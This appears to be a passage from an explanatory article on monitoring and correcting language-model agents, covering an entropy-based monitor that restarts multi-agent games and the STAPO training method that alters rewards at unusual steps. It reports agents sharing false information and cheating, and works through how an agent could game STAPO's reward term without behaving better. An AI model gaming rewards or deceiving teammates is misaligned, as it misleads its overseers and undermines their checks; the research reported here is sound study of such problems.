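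Whenever an agent names a suspect, the monitor measures the agent's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the model gives the suspects. The entropy is 1 bit if two suspects are equally likely, but about 0.2 bits if their probabilities are 97% and 3%. A simple classifier, trained on 210 games with known results, estimates the team's chance of winning from the highest entropy, two other measures of the probabilities' spread, and the number of turns so far. If the estimate is too low, the monitor wipes the conversation and restarts the game, with a limit of one or two restarts.

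The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Intervention | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| One restart allowed | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Two restarts allowed | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Restarts triggered by the worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Redoing only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |

A restart gives the team a second attempt, so even badly timed restarts might help. The worst monitor's result suggests this effect is small and that most of the gain comes from restarting the right games. The largest gain, 17.4 percentage points, was with Llama 3.1 70B in a harder version with 14 suspects and up to two restarts.

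Redoing only the flagged agent's step didn't help, perhaps because any false statement stayed in the conversation for the agent to read again. The monitor also can't identify which agent made the mistake, because its only training signal was whether the team won. If the agent with the descriptions gives a false answer, the agent asking the questions may be the one that becomes uncertain. Restarting the whole conversation removes the error without anyone having to find its source.

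Barbi and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the monitor stepped in. In 48%, an agent had shared false information, and in another 28%, an agent had repeated itself, lost track of its role or forgotten something important. They found no problem in the remaining 24%, which may be false positives. They didn't report how often the same problems appeared in games where the monitor didn't step in, so these figures don't measure how many problems it missed.

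Restarts are much less useful when actions have lasting effects. In a second game, agents share a stock of fish that doubles each round up to a limit. Since they can't put back the fish they have caught, the monitor can only restart their latest discussion. With Qwen 1.5 110B, the stock survived in 11 of 20 games with the monitor and 7 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A monitor would have the same problem with a team of agents that had already deleted a customer's files.

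Agents can also detect each other's misconduct without being able to correct it. In a September 2026 Google DeepMind study of 100 agents, some agents reported others' cheating but had no power to punish it. The compliant apple collectors could at least boycott a defector.

### Changing the reward only at unusual steps

When designers train a language-model agent by reinforcement learning, they can correct it through its reward. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with single agents in text simulations of household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In long tasks, such agents sometimes lose track of the goal or of what they have already done. A reward at the end of the task doesn't show at which step this happened.

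STAPO looks for these steps by measuring how uncertain the agent is compared with other times it was in the same situation. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the training program groups the steps that start from the same situation. It calculates the average entropy *H* of the tokens in each step, and then

normalised entropy = (*H* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The program flags a step if this score is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores in the training batch. If the middle half runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the normal range is −2 to 2. An entropy of 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12 scores 2.5, so the program flags it. An entropy of 1.4 in a group with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores only 0.5, so the program doesn't flag it. The second agent is more uncertain, but other agents in its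 situation are too. The program also flags unusually low entropy.

With a normal range of −2 to 2, the program could flag a step only if the agent had visited that situation at least six times, because no score in a group of *n* steps can exceed √(*n* − 1).

At flagged steps only, the training objective gains two terms:

α × *R* − γ × *P*

*R* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choices with the full prompt and its choices when the prompt omits the goal and history. It rewards the agent for using that information. Suppose an agent has to put an apple in the fridge. With the full prompt, it opens the fridge with probability 0.9 and a drawer with probability 0.1. Without the goal and history, it picks each with probability 0.5, so *R* is 0.37.

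The agent could also increase *R* without behaving any better. If it learned to open the drawer with probability 0.9 whenever the goal was missing, *R* would rise to 1.76, even though its behaviour with the full prompt stayed the same. The penalty *P* discourages this by measuring how far the agent's choices without the goal and history have moved from those of a fixed reference model. If the reference model picks each option half the time, *P* is 0.37 in this case. With both terms weighted at 1, the agent would still score 1.39 with this change, compared with 0.37 without it, so the penalty reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it.

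The results were still good. The table shows average success rates over three training runs for STAPO and for GiGPO, a similar training method without the two extra terms.

| Model | Task | GiGPO | STAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | ALFWorld | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| | WebShop | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| | WebShop | 72.8% | 77.6% |

The WebShop gains are not much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.5 to 3.9 points. When the researchers flagged steps by ordinary entropy instead, the smaller model reached 89.6% on ALFWorld and 67.2% on WebShop. Roughly half of the smaller model's gain therefore came from comparing each step with others in the same situation.

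Agents trained with STAPO also produced a smaller share of flagged steps than those trained with GiGPO, and their success at the tasks rose. The detector doesn't measure task success, so this rise suggests that the agents improved rather than only learning to avoid flags.

*MiRL* (October 2026) also changes a single agent's reward, but it adds a reward for avoiding a known misbehaviour, so designers have to identify the misbehaviour first. STAPO doesn't require this, but a flag from its entropy test doesn't show what the agent did wrong.

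STAPO would be harder to use in a team. An agent's situation would then include its teammates' latest messages, which are rarely the same twice, so most groups might be too small to produce a flag. Qi and colleagues group similar texts in their question-answering tests, and a team could do the same. But two conversations can be identical except for one false number from a teammate, and the agent might be right to be more uncertain in the conversation with the false number.
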